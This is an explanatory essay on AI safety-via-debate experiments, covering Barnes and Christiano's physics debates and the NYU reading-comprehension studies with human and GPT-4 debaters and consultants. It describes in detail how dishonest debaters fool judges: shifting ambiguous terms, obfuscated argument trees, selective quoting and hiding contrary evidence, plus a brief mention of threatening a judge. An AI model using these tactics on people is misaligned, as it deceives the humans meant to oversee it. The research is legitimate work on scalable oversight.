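1. When the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower.
2. Its displacement increases.
3. Therefore water spills over the edge.

To see what is wrong with this, suppose the ice weighs 900 kilograms and takes up about 1,000 litres, and the bubble takes up another 200 litres, all of it below the waterline. To float, the iceberg has to displace 900 litres of water. At first, 700 litres of ice and 200 litres of air displace that much between them. When the air escapes, water fills the hole and the ice has to displace all 900 litres by itself, so it sinks until 900 litres of ice are under water.

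| Meaning of "the iceberg" | Displacement before | Displacement after | "Its displacement increases" | "Therefore water spills over" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the ice | 700 litres | 900 litres | True | Doesn't follow, because 200 litres of water went into the hole |
| The ice and the air bubble | 900 litres | 900 litres | False | Would follow if the displacement had increased |

Neither meaning makes both steps correct, so Bob avoids choosing one. If Alice disputes that the displacement increases, he says he meant only the ice. If she disputes that water spills over, he says he meant the whole iceberg, including the air. The judge concentrates on one branch of the argument, where Bob's reading looks natural, and may not notice that he needs a different reading elsewhere.

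Alice can try to explain this, but the explanation Barnes and colleagues suggest is about 220 characters long, nearly her whole allowance, and they report that such explanations didn't work reliably. The judge can't penalize everyone who is ambiguous, because at this length Alice will be ambiguous too. "Displacement" can also mean the volume of ice below the waterline or the water that the iceberg's weight pushes aside, and it could even include the air that the iceberg displaces. The team expected the problem to get much worse with concepts that are harder to explain than volume.

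### Questioning an earlier copy

The solution was to let Alice cross-examine a copy of Bob saved right after he made the statement. The copy has no information about the rest of the debate after that point.

In the iceberg debate, Alice asks a copy of Bob from earlier in the debate whether "the iceberg's displacement" refers to the ice and the air or only to the ice. The later Bob would check which step she was attacking before he answered, but the copy can't, so it doesn't know which answer will help Bob.

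If the copy says it means only the ice, Alice accepts that the ice's displacement increases but disputes the conclusion. Water spills over only if the total displacement increases, and Bob hasn't argued that it does.

If the copy includes the air, Barnes and colleagues have Alice attack the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air escapes instead of sinking. With the figures above, she could just as well attack the claim that the displacement increases, because it stays at 900 litres.

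The copy might also answer differently each time, in which case Alice can ask it the same question perhaps ten times and show the judge two contradictory answers. If the copy refuses to choose, she can rephrase the question and quote the refusal as evidence that Bob is being evasive. For instance, if he says a claim is neither true nor false, she can use this against him when he later relies on that claim.

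All this takes very little of the judge's time. Questions and answers are limited to 200 characters each, and the questioning takes place outside the main debate, so the judge reads only the exchanges that a debater chooses to quote.

Barnes told Filan that she had first wanted debaters to write down in advance every claim they might need. This was hopeless because the debate could go in too many directions. Questioning a copy of Bob has much the same effect without the list, since Bob only has to reveal the parts of his position that Alice asks about.

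The method assumes that Alice can predict Bob's answers and so knows which step to attack. Barnes and colleagues justify this on the grounds that the debaters are copies of one model and know the same things. A reader of their report objected that two copies with different tasks might each concentrate on their own task and learn little about the other's. The reply was that the debaters could share activations, the intermediate results of the model's computation, as well as the trained weights.

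Barnes and colleagues had a more basic worry that training might produce strange or unstable behaviour. Bob does best when his answers are unpredictable to Alice but consistent across his own copies, even though Alice is a copy of the same model. The researchers compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are identical, and teammates can't coordinate in secret but lose unless they make the same move. They think this game has no equilibrium. If they are right, this is a serious problem, because the argument for debate depends on what debaters do in equilibrium.

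### Standing in for copies of people

Since nobody can save a copy of a human debater, one substitute the team used was backtracking. The debaters tell each other in advance, as fully as possible, how they would answer questions about their statements. If Bob gives an answer Alice didn't expect, the debate returns to the point where he first used the disputed term. He settles on an answer, and they replay the debate from there.

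Backtracking requires good faith, because a debater who is about to lose could keep sending the debate back. Barnes and colleagues accept this on the grounds that they only need to reproduce the incentives an AI debater would have. But a Bob who explains his intentions to Alice is fairly cooperative for a dishonest debater. Debates with backtracking can show whether Alice wins once Bob has committed himself to a meaning, but not whether questioning a copy would force an uncooperative Bob to commit himself.

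The team also designed a version with two people on each side. Bob's partner leaves the room and later reads the debate only up to the statement in question. He then answers Alice's question without knowing Bob's answer. Alice's partner sees both answers and guesses which one came from Bob's partner. If the guess is right, Alice's side wins.

Barnes and colleagues hadn't tested this version when they published it, and a reader quickly found a flaw. A blind guess is right half the time, so any team that expects to lose should demand a challenge. The simpler December 2020 version drops the guessing. The absent teammate answers the cross-examination questions instead, which gives debaters a reason to leave their teammates clear notes about what they mean.

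### Asking the same question again and again

Recursion also lets a debater stall. If the rules choose a debater at random to decide where the debate goes next, Bob can ask the same question again whenever he is chosen. The debate may then never reach a claim simple enough for the judge to assess.

This is a serious problem even if it only produces a draw. Barnes told Filan that the team worried about dishonest debaters forcing draws as much as about them winning, because a procedure that keeps ending in draws is useless.

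Under the team's rules, both debaters say after each round whether they are willing to give up a small part of their score to choose the next topic. If only one is willing, that debater chooses. If both are, one is picked at random, and if neither is, the debate ends.

Suppose a debater gains 100 points for a win and loses 2 for each choice. Alice knows that Bob has made a mistake and needs ten choices to reach it, so she loses 20 points and gains 100. Bob can also give up 2 points to repeat his question, but if Alice's argument is sound, he will never reach a mistake that earns those points back. The scheme relies on Alice knowing which choices lead to the mistake, and the team eventually found arguments where she doesn't.

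### Sounding too certain

Honest debaters are sometimes unsure, so the rules had to let debaters answer with probabilities. This allowed dishonest debaters to win by exaggerating their confidence. Barnes and Christiano give the example of a claim with a 98 per cent chance of being true. The honest debater says 98 per cent and the dishonest one says 99.99 per cent. If the claim turns out to be true, 99.99 per cent was the better answer, so the dishonest debater wins 98 times out of 100. A model trained to win as often as possible would learn to be overconfident.

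The team's solution was a proper scoring rule, which scores probabilities so that a debater does best on average by stating what it really believes. Their rule rewards debaters according to how strongly the outcome favours one answer over the other. If the claim is true, the dishonest debater has given the outcome only about 1.02 times as much probability as the honest one. If it is false, the honest debater has given the outcome 200 times as much probability as the dishonest one, 2 per cent against 0.01 per cent.

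The score is the logarithm of this ratio. With natural logarithms, the dishonest debater gains about 0.02 points each time the claim is true and loses about 5.3 each time it is false. Over 100 such debates, it gains about 2 points and loses about 10.6. Training must then maximize the expected score instead of the number of wins.

Separate probabilities can also misrepresent what Alice knows. Suppose Bob's argument needs both A and B to be true, and Alice is sure that exactly one of them is false but can't tell which. If she gives each a probability of 50 per cent and the judge treats them as independent, the judge would calculate a 25 per cent chance that both are true, although Alice believes the chance is zero. The rules therefore make debaters answer each question assuming that the questioner answered his own earlier questions correctly. Alice says that A has a 50 per cent chance of being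 true and that B has no chance if A is true.

### How well did the team test the rules?

The evidence is strongest for evasion, misleading frameworks and ambiguity, because the team describes these as happening in its debates. It is less clear whether anyone won by asking the same question repeatedly or by exaggerating a probability. Barnes and Christiano list both as problems with fixes, but they don't say whether debaters used them or the team foresaw them while designing the rules.

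The team tested its fixes informally. In 2019 it relied mostly on its own members, because its rules still had many failures that were easy to find. Barnes told Filan that "experiments is a slightly strong word" for her work, which she described as "fiddling around" with people who pretended to be models. Barnes and colleagues say that cross-examination looked promising in several practical examples, but that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat it.

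In August 2020, Barnes described plans for a harder test in *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, which invited people who were good at physics and "very good at argumentation and deception" to play the dishonest side. They would face trained honest debaters, and screened Mechanical Turk workers would have five minutes to judge the final round. The team expected honest debaters to win if they understood why their answer was right and had practised a little. If the first recruits didn't find a flaw in the rules, the team planned to bring in more people or offer prizes for dishonest wins.

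The December report doesn't give these recruits' win rate, but it does describe some improvements to the experiments. Online workers from another service, Positly, had judged poorly, partly because they weren't paying attention, so the team introduced a screening test. Judges had to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong. The team also kept debaters from arguing over a puzzle's wording by adding a "question-definer", who could settle what the wording meant without seeing the debate.

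Neither report gives the number of debates, the judges' overall accuracy or the share of dishonest wins due to each tactic. Neither compares results on the same questions with and without a given rule, or shows whether the team ever reached its target of 90 per cent. In 2021 Barnes told Filan that the team thought it had fixed ambiguity and the failure to focus on the right part of an argument. There are good reasons to think the new rules would help, but readers can't check the designers' assessment that they fixed these problems against published figures.

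The team assumed that judges would follow their instructions, so it did little to study how a debater might persuade them not to. Barnes told Filan that instead of arguing about physics, a debater might, for example, threaten that the judge will suffer horribly for picking the other side. The team hoped that short statements and checks for suspicious rhetoric would prevent this, but Barnes said it hadn't given the problem much thought.

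## Did the physics debates produce arguments that no one could refute?

Barnes and Christiano believed the debates did. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question the team had been studying, and it would look no different from an honest argument. They published three examples but gave no figures on how often such arguments won, and they hadn't systematically asked other experts to look for the errors.

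The physics examples matter because they are the main evidence in the report that people can often build such arguments in ordinary language.

### The two water pipes

Barnes and colleagues describe an early case from 2019, in which Barnes played both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water further.

As the honest debater, Barnes was confident that without friction the water would go equally far from both pipes, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. Any sound argument for a difference would therefore have to involve friction or some other loss of energy. As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle, that at a constant height the pressure in a fluid is lower where it flows faster. This suggested that one pipe had higher pressure, which should make its water squirt further. But Bernoulli's principle assumes that no energy is lost,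 so the argument had to be wrong. Barnes was fairly sure of this but couldn't find the flaw.

Like Alice's primality test, the perpetual motion argument showed that the conclusion was false but not which step had failed. However, the Bernoulli argument is only a few steps long, and finding its flaw doesn't look infeasible. Under Bernoulli's principle, the water in the higher-pressure pipe also moves more slowly, and without friction the two effects should cancel out. Someone who teaches fluid mechanics could probably have pointed this out quickly. The case shows that an honest debater can get stuck, but it doesn't show that the argument was too large to search.

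The honest side might have won anyway, because the perpetual motion argument is simpler and more convincing. Barnes and colleagues considered this but didn't want to rely on it, because the judge would then be weighing two large arguments again.

### Building an argument in ordinary language

By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano had a general method. Bob starts with the answer he has to defend and looks for a sub-claim with these properties:

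- If his answer were right, the sub-claim would probably be true.
- If his answer is wrong, the sub-claim still has about a 50 per cent chance of being true.
- If the sub-claim is false but Bob can assume that it is true, he can use it to support his answer.
- It sounds like something an honest debater would say.

Bob then argues that the sub-claim is true and that it implies his answer. If Alice challenges either part, he defends it in the same way, with another sub-claim.

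Here is a simplified example that isn't one of the team's own. A ball circles a pole on a string, which gets shorter as it winds around the pole. Ignoring gravity and friction, does the ball speed up? It doesn't, because the string always pulls at right angles to the ball's motion and so does no work on it. Bob says it does, and his sub-claim is that once half the string has wound up, the string pulls more than twice as hard as before.

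Bob's sub-claim is that the string pulls more than twice as hard when its free length is halved. This would be true if the ball had sped up. It would also help Bob, because the pull needed to keep the ball on its curved path is proportional to the square of its speed divided by the free length of the string. If the pull more than doubles when that length is halved, the ball must be moving faster. Bob's inference is therefore correct, but his sub-claim is false because the pull exactly doubles. Someone who hasn't worked out the forces might still give the sub-claim even odds.

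Alice needs only one formula to work this out, so Bob would lose if he stopped here. He has to support his claim about the pull with further sub-claims that neither of them can check as easily. If a sub-claim is true and Alice attacks it, Bob is defending the truth. If it is false and she attacks the inference instead, Bob can assume something false, which makes a false conclusion easier to reach. Barnes and Christiano argue that after many rounds, Bob is either defending a true claim or can assume many relevant falsehoods.

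A counting example from Barnes and colleagues shows how a debater can spread a single lie thinly over a large argument. Suppose both debaters know that a range contains 1,000 numbers with some property, but Bob claims it contains 1,008. They can count small intervals exactly but only estimate large ones. Bob splits the range in two, estimates the count for each half and adds about 4 to each estimate, so that the halves add up to 1,008. Alice also has only estimates, so she has to guess which half to challenge.

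After ten such splits, there are 1,024 small intervals, and Bob's count is wrong in only about eight of them. Alice therefore has less than a 1 per cent chance of ending up at one of those. If she ends up at any other, the judge checks a correct figure. For this to work, Bob's estimates have to be fairly accurate and his original lie small.

### The three dishonest trees

The three published examples are about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Barnes and Christiano laid out each argument as a tree, with the physics question at the top and sub-questions below it. Each question has an honest answer and a dishonest one. The dishonest answers to a question's sub-questions should together imply the dishonest answer to that question. In one tree, Bob answers "yes" to two sub-questions and concludes that the right answer to the main question is "It speeds up".

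A tree can fail because the answers to some sub-questions don't imply the answer above them, or because one of Bob's answers is obviously worse than Alice's. Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the flaw in these trees without looking at every node. At all the early branches, it was unclear which half contained the flaw.

A reader of the ball example found it odd that Alice's probabilities cast equal doubt on every part of Bob's argument, as if she knew only that the conclusion was false. If an argument has 25 steps, exactly one is false, and Alice has no idea which, she should give each step a 96 per cent chance of being true. The judge can see from those figures that she rejects the conclusion, but not where to look for the mistake.

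These examples aren't easy to check independently. The report links to the trees instead of including them in its text, and one reader reported getting a "permission denied" message from a link but didn't say which one. Another reader asked the team to publish its questions, arguments and counter-claims for others to use.

### The honest trees

Bob's trees would be easy to recognise if honest arguments were short and simple. Barnes and Christiano therefore laid out parts of two honest arguments for comparison, on the questions "Switch" and "Three bergs".

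The "Switch" tree had around 30 nodes when less than half of it was expanded. The largest disagreement among the claims at the bottom was between a probability of about 100 per cent and 96 per cent. Barnes and Christiano estimate that the judge would often have to be at least 99 per cent confident to side with the honest debater on claims like these, which they call probably unreasonable.

The threshold is so high because the team used a logarithmic scoring rule. Suppose Alice gives a claim a 99.9 per cent chance of being true and Bob gives it 96 per cent. Alice scores about 0.04 points more than Bob if the claim is true and about 3.7 points less if it is false. Her average score is higher than Bob's only if the claim is more than about 98.9 per cent likely to be true. A layperson who is 95 per cent sure of one step in a physics argument is already quite confident, but should still favour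 Bob.

The "Three bergs" tree had more than 20 nodes, but only one branch had reached a claim the judge could decide. According to the notes on the tree, the honest side would probably lose if the judge had to rule on the ninth node, because its author hadn't thought hard enough about which Wikipedia quotations would be available. The honest debater would have to restructure that part to cover all the forces on the iceberg, including gravity and its buoyancy in both water and air. Better preparation might have prevented such a loss.

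These trees support the claim that honest arguments can be long and fragile too, but they also suggest the examples were fairly small. If 30 nodes are less than half of the "Switch" tree, the whole tree has more than 60, and perhaps many more. A patient physicist could check 60 nodes in an afternoon. If Bob's trees were of a similar size, they might defeat a debate that follows a single path from top to bottom, but not an expert who reads the whole tree.

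Having both debaters write out their arguments in advance, which Barnes accepted for short arguments, might therefore have worked on these examples. The concern is that Bob could keep expanding his tree until nobody could read it all. Three hand-drawn trees can show how he would begin, but not that he could continue for thousands of nodes without saying something obviously false.

### What the team didn't measure

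Barnes and Christiano constructed the examples and also assessed how hard they were to refute. They don't say how long anyone searched for the flaws, and they don't report testing whether judges could tell honest trees from dishonest ones in a mixed set. The claim that the trees are hard to distinguish therefore rests on the team's own comparison.

When a reader asked whether the team had shown the arguments to other experts to see if they could find the flaws, Barnes answered, "Not systematically". She said she would be excited about people testing this. She also warned that models might be able to make such arguments even if people aren't naturally very good at it.

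It's also unclear how many debates these arguments affected. Barnes and Christiano think the problem caused serious trouble in debates between people, but they give no count. The claim about "all" the physics questions concerns what Bob could construct, so it doesn't show how often he won. The team also deliberately avoided questions where Alice could have used a simple, decisive argument for the right answer instead of searching Bob's tree.

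The team also found examples outside its structured debates. One came from a format in which one debater explains and the other asks questions, and then they swap roles. Two came from free-text debates. Barnes and Christiano concede that the tactic is less clearly useful in these formats, since easier ones are available. A debater might have more reason to use it once the rules block the easier ones.

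### Could Alice argue that Bob's argument is suspicious?

One reader suggested that if Alice can't find the flaw, she should start a debate about whether Bob's argument is obfuscated. Barnes called this the obvious next step, but she worried that Alice's reasons for suspicion might be hard to justify in a debate. Alice may have learned from solving many physics problems that one approach tends to make things messy while another feels cleaner, but this doesn't give the judge a step to check.

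In her 2021 interview with Filan, Barnes gave the example of two debaters who disagree about how to tackle a physics problem. One says that using conservation of energy is more likely to give the right answer than adding up all the forces. She has no logical proof, but conservation of energy has worked better on the problems she has tried. The other says that forces worked better on the many problems he has tried. To settle this by debate, they would have to go back over all those problems. A model would face the same difficulty, because it has no record of how well each of its intuitions worked on each piece of training data.

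The ball example shows why such a preference could help. Alice can answer the question in one line by noting that the string does no work, while Bob needs a long argument about forces. A judge who knew that energy arguments are usually simpler would have some reason to distrust Bob's argument.

Barnes told Filan about a possible remedy called imitative generalization. A system would go through the data once and produce something like a guidebook to what it had learned, instead of defending an intuition anew in each debate. People could question the guidebook and check whether it was plausible. For the physics problem, the judge could look up when energy arguments work better. But Barnes said the researchers didn't yet have a version that seemed likely to work, partly because a guidebook containing everything a large model knows might be too long or too strange for people to understand.

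### Is physics a special case?

The same reader understood the finding to mean that an expert can generally argue for a false conclusion in a way that doesn't immediately look suspect and whose flaw an equally competent expert can't identify. The reader found this surprising and wondered whether it was unique to physics. Barnes accepted the summary but added that the argument only has to look unsuspicious to the judge, since an expert may find it suspicious and still be unable to explain why. She didn't say in her reply whether the finding would hold in other subjects.

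She later told Filan that in a debate about mechanics, she might notice that an argument looked odd because energy arguments are generally simpler, but in one about quantum physics, she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like. This suggests that the tactic depends heavily on how unfamiliar the judge is with the subject. Introductory mechanics may even be one of the harder subjects to use it in, because many people know a little mechanics.

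Another reader objected that most bad arguments in real life don't work this way. People with opposing worldviews each hold beliefs that support one another, so when a critic attacks one belief, they can defend it with another. They are unlikely to end a debate agreeing about each step. This could be a serious problem for debate on moral or political questions, but it isn't obfuscation, because each side can say exactly which of the other's steps it rejects.

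### Barnes's later assessment

In her interview with Filan, Barnes was more cautious about the evidence than the 2020 report might suggest. She said the team had come up with a number of these arguments and "eyeballed" them, and that people seemed able to get good at generating them with practice. But the team hadn't robustly shown this by experiment, and she didn't think its evidence should necessarily convince other people. She was still pessimistic, and thought the problem made debate significantly less powerful than the team had hoped.

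The team was convinced enough to move on to other work, although Barnes called the result "really not very solid". She hoped someone would test whether obfuscated arguments exist and whether people can tell them from honest ones.

Even then, she thought, a negative result with people might not be very convincing. People may be bad at inventing obfuscated arguments because they don't usually think that way, whereas models trained to debate could become very good at it. This is reasonable, but it means that human debaters can show the tactic is possible more easily than they can refute the claim, since those who fail may just need more practice.

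There doesn't seem to be a published repeat of the physics test with other experts or with current models. A direct test would give physicists who know the right answer a mixture of honest and dishonest trees, let them search for much longer than a debate lasts, and see whether they find the flaws. Judges who know little physics would then say which trees they trust. The trees would need to vary in size to show whether Bob's arguments become harder to refute as they grow or just more obviously strange.

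The gap may have partly practical causes. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains that it is difficult to set up repeatable tests in which non-experts use debate to reach expert-level answers. Researchers have therefore often used questions about long texts instead. *alignment workshop 2023* (2023), a slide deck from New York University, considers GPQA, a set of difficult science questions on which GPT-4 scored 39 per cent even with a search engine. The slides conclude that full demonstrations with AI debaters on those questions would have to wait for better language models. Models have improved greatly since then, so this is no longer a good reason not to try.

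Questions about a long text are a poor way to test obfuscation in particular, because Alice can usually search the text for a passage that contradicts Bob and show the judge any she finds. In the physics examples, she had no such passage to look for.

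## How do dishonest debaters win when the judge sees only quotes?

When the debaters have read a text that the judge hasn't, the dishonest debater can rely on selective quoting instead of an obfuscated argument.

Researchers at New York University tested this kind of debate with QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Each question has four answer choices, and the debates used only the right one and the most tempting wrong one. Judges can rarely guess the answer from general knowledge because the stories are fiction.

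### Debates of one or two turns

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 freelance writers to read the stories and argue for one of the two answers. Each argument could have up to 500 characters and came with one to three quotations of up to 250 characters each. When a judge chose the answer a writer had defended, the writer earned 10 cents if it was right and 50 cents if it was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

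The 194 judges had 90 seconds per question, so they could open the whole story but didn't have time to read it. In one condition they had only the story, in another they also saw both writers' quotations, and in a third they saw the arguments as well. The table gives their accuracy in per cent, grouped by what made the wrong answer tempting.

| Why the wrong answer was tempting | Story only | With quotations | With quotations and arguments |
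|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried readers often chose it | 70.2 | 74.0 | 71.2 |
| Careful readers rated it the best wrong answer | 62.5 | 72.3 | 67.7 |
| Both | 68.0 | 73.3 | 71.7 |

The quotations helped, even though half of them came from writers defending wrong answers. Accuracy was slightly lower with the arguments, but Parrish and colleagues conclude that the arguments had no clear effect.

Many judges may have paid the arguments little attention. The median judge took 54 seconds with the quotations alone and 57 seconds with the arguments as well, although two arguments could add 1,000 characters of reading. In a survey of 91 judges, 51 said they had used the arguments and 21 said they had ignored them, some after finding them too misleading. These answers didn't predict how accurate a judge was. When judges could read the arguments, each additional quotation raised an answer's share of the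 votes by 4.2 percentage points, so a dishonest writer could gain a little just by quoting more.

In one published example, the question is what shows the humility of Si Pond, a retired space pilot. The right answer is that he doesn't expect to be a celebrity in a fashionable bar. The wrong answer is his behaviour at a banquet where he receives a gold watch. The writer defending the wrong answer quotes a real line saying Si would have preferred "something a bit more tangible in the way of reward", and presents this as indifference to prestige. But wanting a more valuable present isn't obviously humble, and the opposing writer had no chance to reply and point this out.

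Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, therefore added a round of counter-arguments. They used the more accurate half of a pilot group as judges, allowed them five minutes per judgment and let them abstain. With a weak incentive to abstain, judges who had only the story and the quotations chose the wrong answer 17.5 per cent of the time, compared with 20.7 per cent for those who also read the arguments and counter-arguments. With a stronger incentive to abstain, the figures were 13.7 and 13.3 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant.

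The researchers also read all the arguments about four of the stories. When one answer was clearly right, its defenders relied on facts from the text, while their opponents sometimes took facts out of context or lied. When the question depended on interpretation, such as the mood of a story, both sides could be about equally convincing.

In one example, the judge is asked about a story in which an alien ship has captured some people. The right answer is that the ship wants to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer is that it wants to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. Both writers quote the same line, in which the ship worries that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. The dishonest writer argues that this concern is typical of bounty hunters. The honest writer replies that the story never mentions bounty hunters, and quotes the ship's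 assurance that its masters "merely wish to question and examine you". The dishonest writer, in turn, calls the honest argument deceptive. A judge in a hurry has to work out which of the two accusations is fair.

Michael and colleagues suggest several reasons why the arguments failed to help. The judges could skim the story themselves, so they may not have needed the debaters much. The writers never had to defend their claims against repeated criticism, and the judges couldn't ask them questions. These reasons are plausible, but Michael and colleagues changed all of these conditions at once in their own experiment, so it can't show which one mattered.

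### Debates in which the judge can't open the story

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, including 12 undergraduates from the university's debate team, to act as both debaters and judges. They chose questions that most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but everyone got right with unlimited time. They also left out questions that a sentence or two of the story might settle.

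A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including quotations, which had a smaller limit of their own. The software highlighted genuine quotations in yellow and showed their position in the story, so the judge knew that the highlighted words were real, but the debater could invent everything else. After each round, the judge said how likely each answer was to be correct, could ask questions, and decided whether to continue.

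| | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 11 points |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 17 points |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 16 points |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 17 points |

Dishonest human debaters won 16 per cent of their debates, while dishonest human consultants deceived the judge 40 per cent of the time. Debates were 68 per cent as long as consultancies, and judges saw an average of 3.5 per cent of the story in debates and 5.8 per cent in consultancies. Michael and colleagues think consultants had to quote more because judges had little reason to believe anything else they said. In a debate, a claim gains some credibility if the opponent can't refute it.

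The ten-point advantage of human debate over consultancy is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). The researchers added consultancy several months after the debates began, and the mix of participants changed in the meantime. The difference remained barely significant when they adjusted for which judges took part. The speaker in *Empirical Progress on Debate* later cautioned that the study covered a single domain.

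GPT-4 was much worse at this kind of deception. When it was a dishonest consultant, judges chose the wrong answer only 13 per cent of the time. In debates, the two GPT-4 debaters together showed the judge 127 characters of new quotations per round, compared with 362 for two human debaters, and about a third of what they quoted was repeated. Later experiments with language models on the same dataset used more capable debaters.

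### Why judges chose the wrong answer

Michael and colleagues examined every human debate and consultancy in which the judge was wrong and tagged each session with what had gone wrong. A session can have several tags. The percentages they report are consistent with totals of 24 debates and 25 consultancies.

| What went wrong | Debates (of 24) | Consultancies (of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest side didn't present important evidence when needed | 11 | 5 |
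| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 9 | 5 |
| Dishonest side played to the judge's false intuition | 7 | 6 |
| Judge stopped too early, after one round | 6 | 2 |
| Honest side didn't respond to the other debater | 5 | 0 |
| Judge misread or misinterpreted the question | 4 | 1 |
| Question or official answer was faulty | 3 | 1 |
| Judge relied on superficial behaviour | 3 | 2 |
| Judge stopped immediately after changing sides | 2 | 1 |
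| Rhetoric and style persuaded the judge | 2 | 2 |
| Honest side said something false and got caught | 2 | 1 |
| Answer depended on slight differences in meaning | 2 | 0 |
| Arguments were hard to follow, even for an attentive judge | 1 | 1 |
| Right answer was only implicit in the story | 1 | 2 |
| Judge couldn't get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | – | 13 |

Most of these categories describe mistakes by the judge or the honest side, so they don't show how often selective quoting won a debate. This is easier to see in consultancy, where the judge never got the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant in 13 of the 25 lost sessions. In a debate, an honest opponent can supply that evidence, but in 11 of the 24 lost debates the opponent failed to use it well. In pilot debates without a judge's questions, honest debaters often stopped too early because they overestimated how strong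 their case looked to someone who hadn't read the story.

Judges also contributed to many of the losses. In eight of the 24 debates, they stopped after one round or immediately after changing their minds, so nobody could answer the argument that had persuaded them. The scoring should have discouraged this, because a judge who was 90 per cent sure would have gained, on average, by accepting the scoring penalty for another round that made them just two percentage points surer. Michael and colleagues suggest that the time and effort of another round may have put judges off.

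One of these debates was about "The Avenger", a story that opens after the narrator, Robert, has killed a man called Peter. The question was what the reader later understands about that scene. The right answer was that Robert is logical but still feels emotional about the killing, and the honest debater quoted a line from the scene in which a tear runs down his cheek. The dishonest debater quoted a much later passage in which Robert calls himself "a being of logic", and fragments about how he does not understand hate, fear, joy and love. The judge dismissed the honest case for relying on early information, even though the question was about the opening. The judge stopped the debate after one round, with 70 per cent on the wrong answer.

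Judges were also overconfident. When they were at least 95 per cent sure of their verdict in a human debate, they were right only 88 per cent of the time. A dishonest debater who makes a judge that confident in the wrong answer has often won, because the judge then sees little reason to continue.

Some of the apparent dishonest wins may be due to bad questions. The debaters' ratings of the official answers suggest that even a perfect judge would have agreed with only about 92.5 per cent of them. If so, bad questions could account for nearly half of the judges' errors, although Michael and colleagues attributed only three lost debates to them. They add that debaters could sometimes guess what a mistaken question-writer had in mind, so a perfect judge may have agreed with more of the official answers than the ratings suggest.

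In a debate about the story "Rx", for example, both possible answers were wrong. The question was what a Red and a Green doctor specialized in, and the options were "Blood, Brain" and "Unknown". One debater quoted a passage showing that the specialties were medicine and surgery, then had to argue that the question-writer must have meant blood and brain. The judge chose "Unknown", the official answer, so the debater who had told the truth about the story lost.

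### The same quotation in a debate and a consultancy

A question about "The Cool War" shows how a true quotation can mislead. Pashkov, a Soviet spy, has orders to go to Stockholm and switch places with an American colonel. There he sells ammunition to two Cuban agents, and the question is why. The right answer is that he wants to use them as scapegoats, and the wrong one is that he wants them to cause trouble for the Americans.

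The dishonest debater had a persuasive quotation from the sale, where Pashkov tells the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The debater also reminded the judge of the Cuban missile crisis, which made this explanation sound even more natural. But Pashkov is a spy talking to his customers, so the line shows what he wants them to believe. His real reason only becomes clear later in the story.

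The honest debater answered with what happens next:

- The Cubans are arrested, and a cache of small arms is found.
- Pashkov hears that the Cubans say "they've been framed by a fat little Russian".
- Pashkov describes himself elsewhere as "short and fat".
- Pashkov leaves an invoice he took from the Cubans in a stolen car.

At first this didn't work. After one round, the judge put 70 per cent on the wrong answer, so the dishonest debater would have won if the debate had ended there. The judge mistakenly complained that the honest side's evidence hadn't mentioned arms, and later apologised. The honest debater then quoted the passage about the invoice and pointed out that all this evidence came after the sale. The judge finished with 99 per cent on the right answer.

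In a consultancy on the same question, a dishonest consultant used the same line about a disturbance near the United States. The judge grew suspicious and asked what evidence might support the other answer. The consultant quoted the start of the passage about the arrests, claimed to have run out of quotation space, and called the other answer a "tough sell". The quotation ended fewer than 20 words before the exchange in which the Cubans say they were framed. The consultant also mentioned that Pashkov had pocketed the invoice, but did not say that he planted it in the car.

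After 11 turns from the consultant, the judge gave the wrong answer a 60 per cent probability, while noting that evidence might be hidden. The judge was right about the hidden evidence but didn't know where to look. An honest opponent could have supplied the missing exchange immediately.

A judge can sometimes find the missing words without an opponent's help. In a consultancy about "Muck Man", the question was what people mainly gain by becoming changelings, whose bodies doctors adapt to other planets. The consultant claimed superhuman powers and quoted a phrase about the advantages of changeling bodies. The judge used the position numbers to ask for the text between the quotations. The consultant supplied the words before and after "hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling" but left out that clause.

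The judge noticed the gap and demanded the full passage. The consultant then supplied the missing clause, which described a law that let convicts shorten their sentences by becoming changelings. This supported the right answer, and the judge moved to 90 per cent on it. Michael and colleagues describe this success as atypical. In feedback sessions, participants noted that a dishonest consultant could resist such questioning by denying that the story contained any contrary evidence, or by appearing cooperative to avoid suspicion.

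### Losing with the right quotation

Sometimes the honest debater finds the refuting passage, shows it to the judge and still loses. In the story "Stalemate in Space", Evelyn hides her thoughts from Perat, an enemy officer who can read minds. The right answer was that he trusts her because she has fooled him. The dishonest debater said that he has read her true thoughts and manipulates her, and quoted a sentence in which she dances for him every night while he never takes "his probe from her mind".

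A few words later, the story undercuts this seemingly strong evidence by adding that "it was not too difficult to elude the probe", and the honest debater quoted that line in reply. But the honest debater also claimed that a different woman had shot Evelyn's father. The opponent disputed this, and the judge asked for evidence that the other woman had been there. When the honest debater couldn't provide it, the judge gave the wrong answer a 99 per cent probability. Michael and colleagues report that the honest debater had lied about the story, apparently thinking it would help.

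A mistake by the honest debater can have the same effect. In a debate about "Jupiter's Joke", the dishonest debater claimed that scorpion-like creatures planned to rob a human visitor and hold him for ransom. To show that their queen disliked humans, he quoted her exclamation, "An earthman?" The honest debater supplied her next words, "Like Pard Hoskins?", and argued that she was angry about one particular man. But the honest debater had also said that some emeralds were already on Jupiter, and the dishonest debater quoted the passage showing that they were on Mars.

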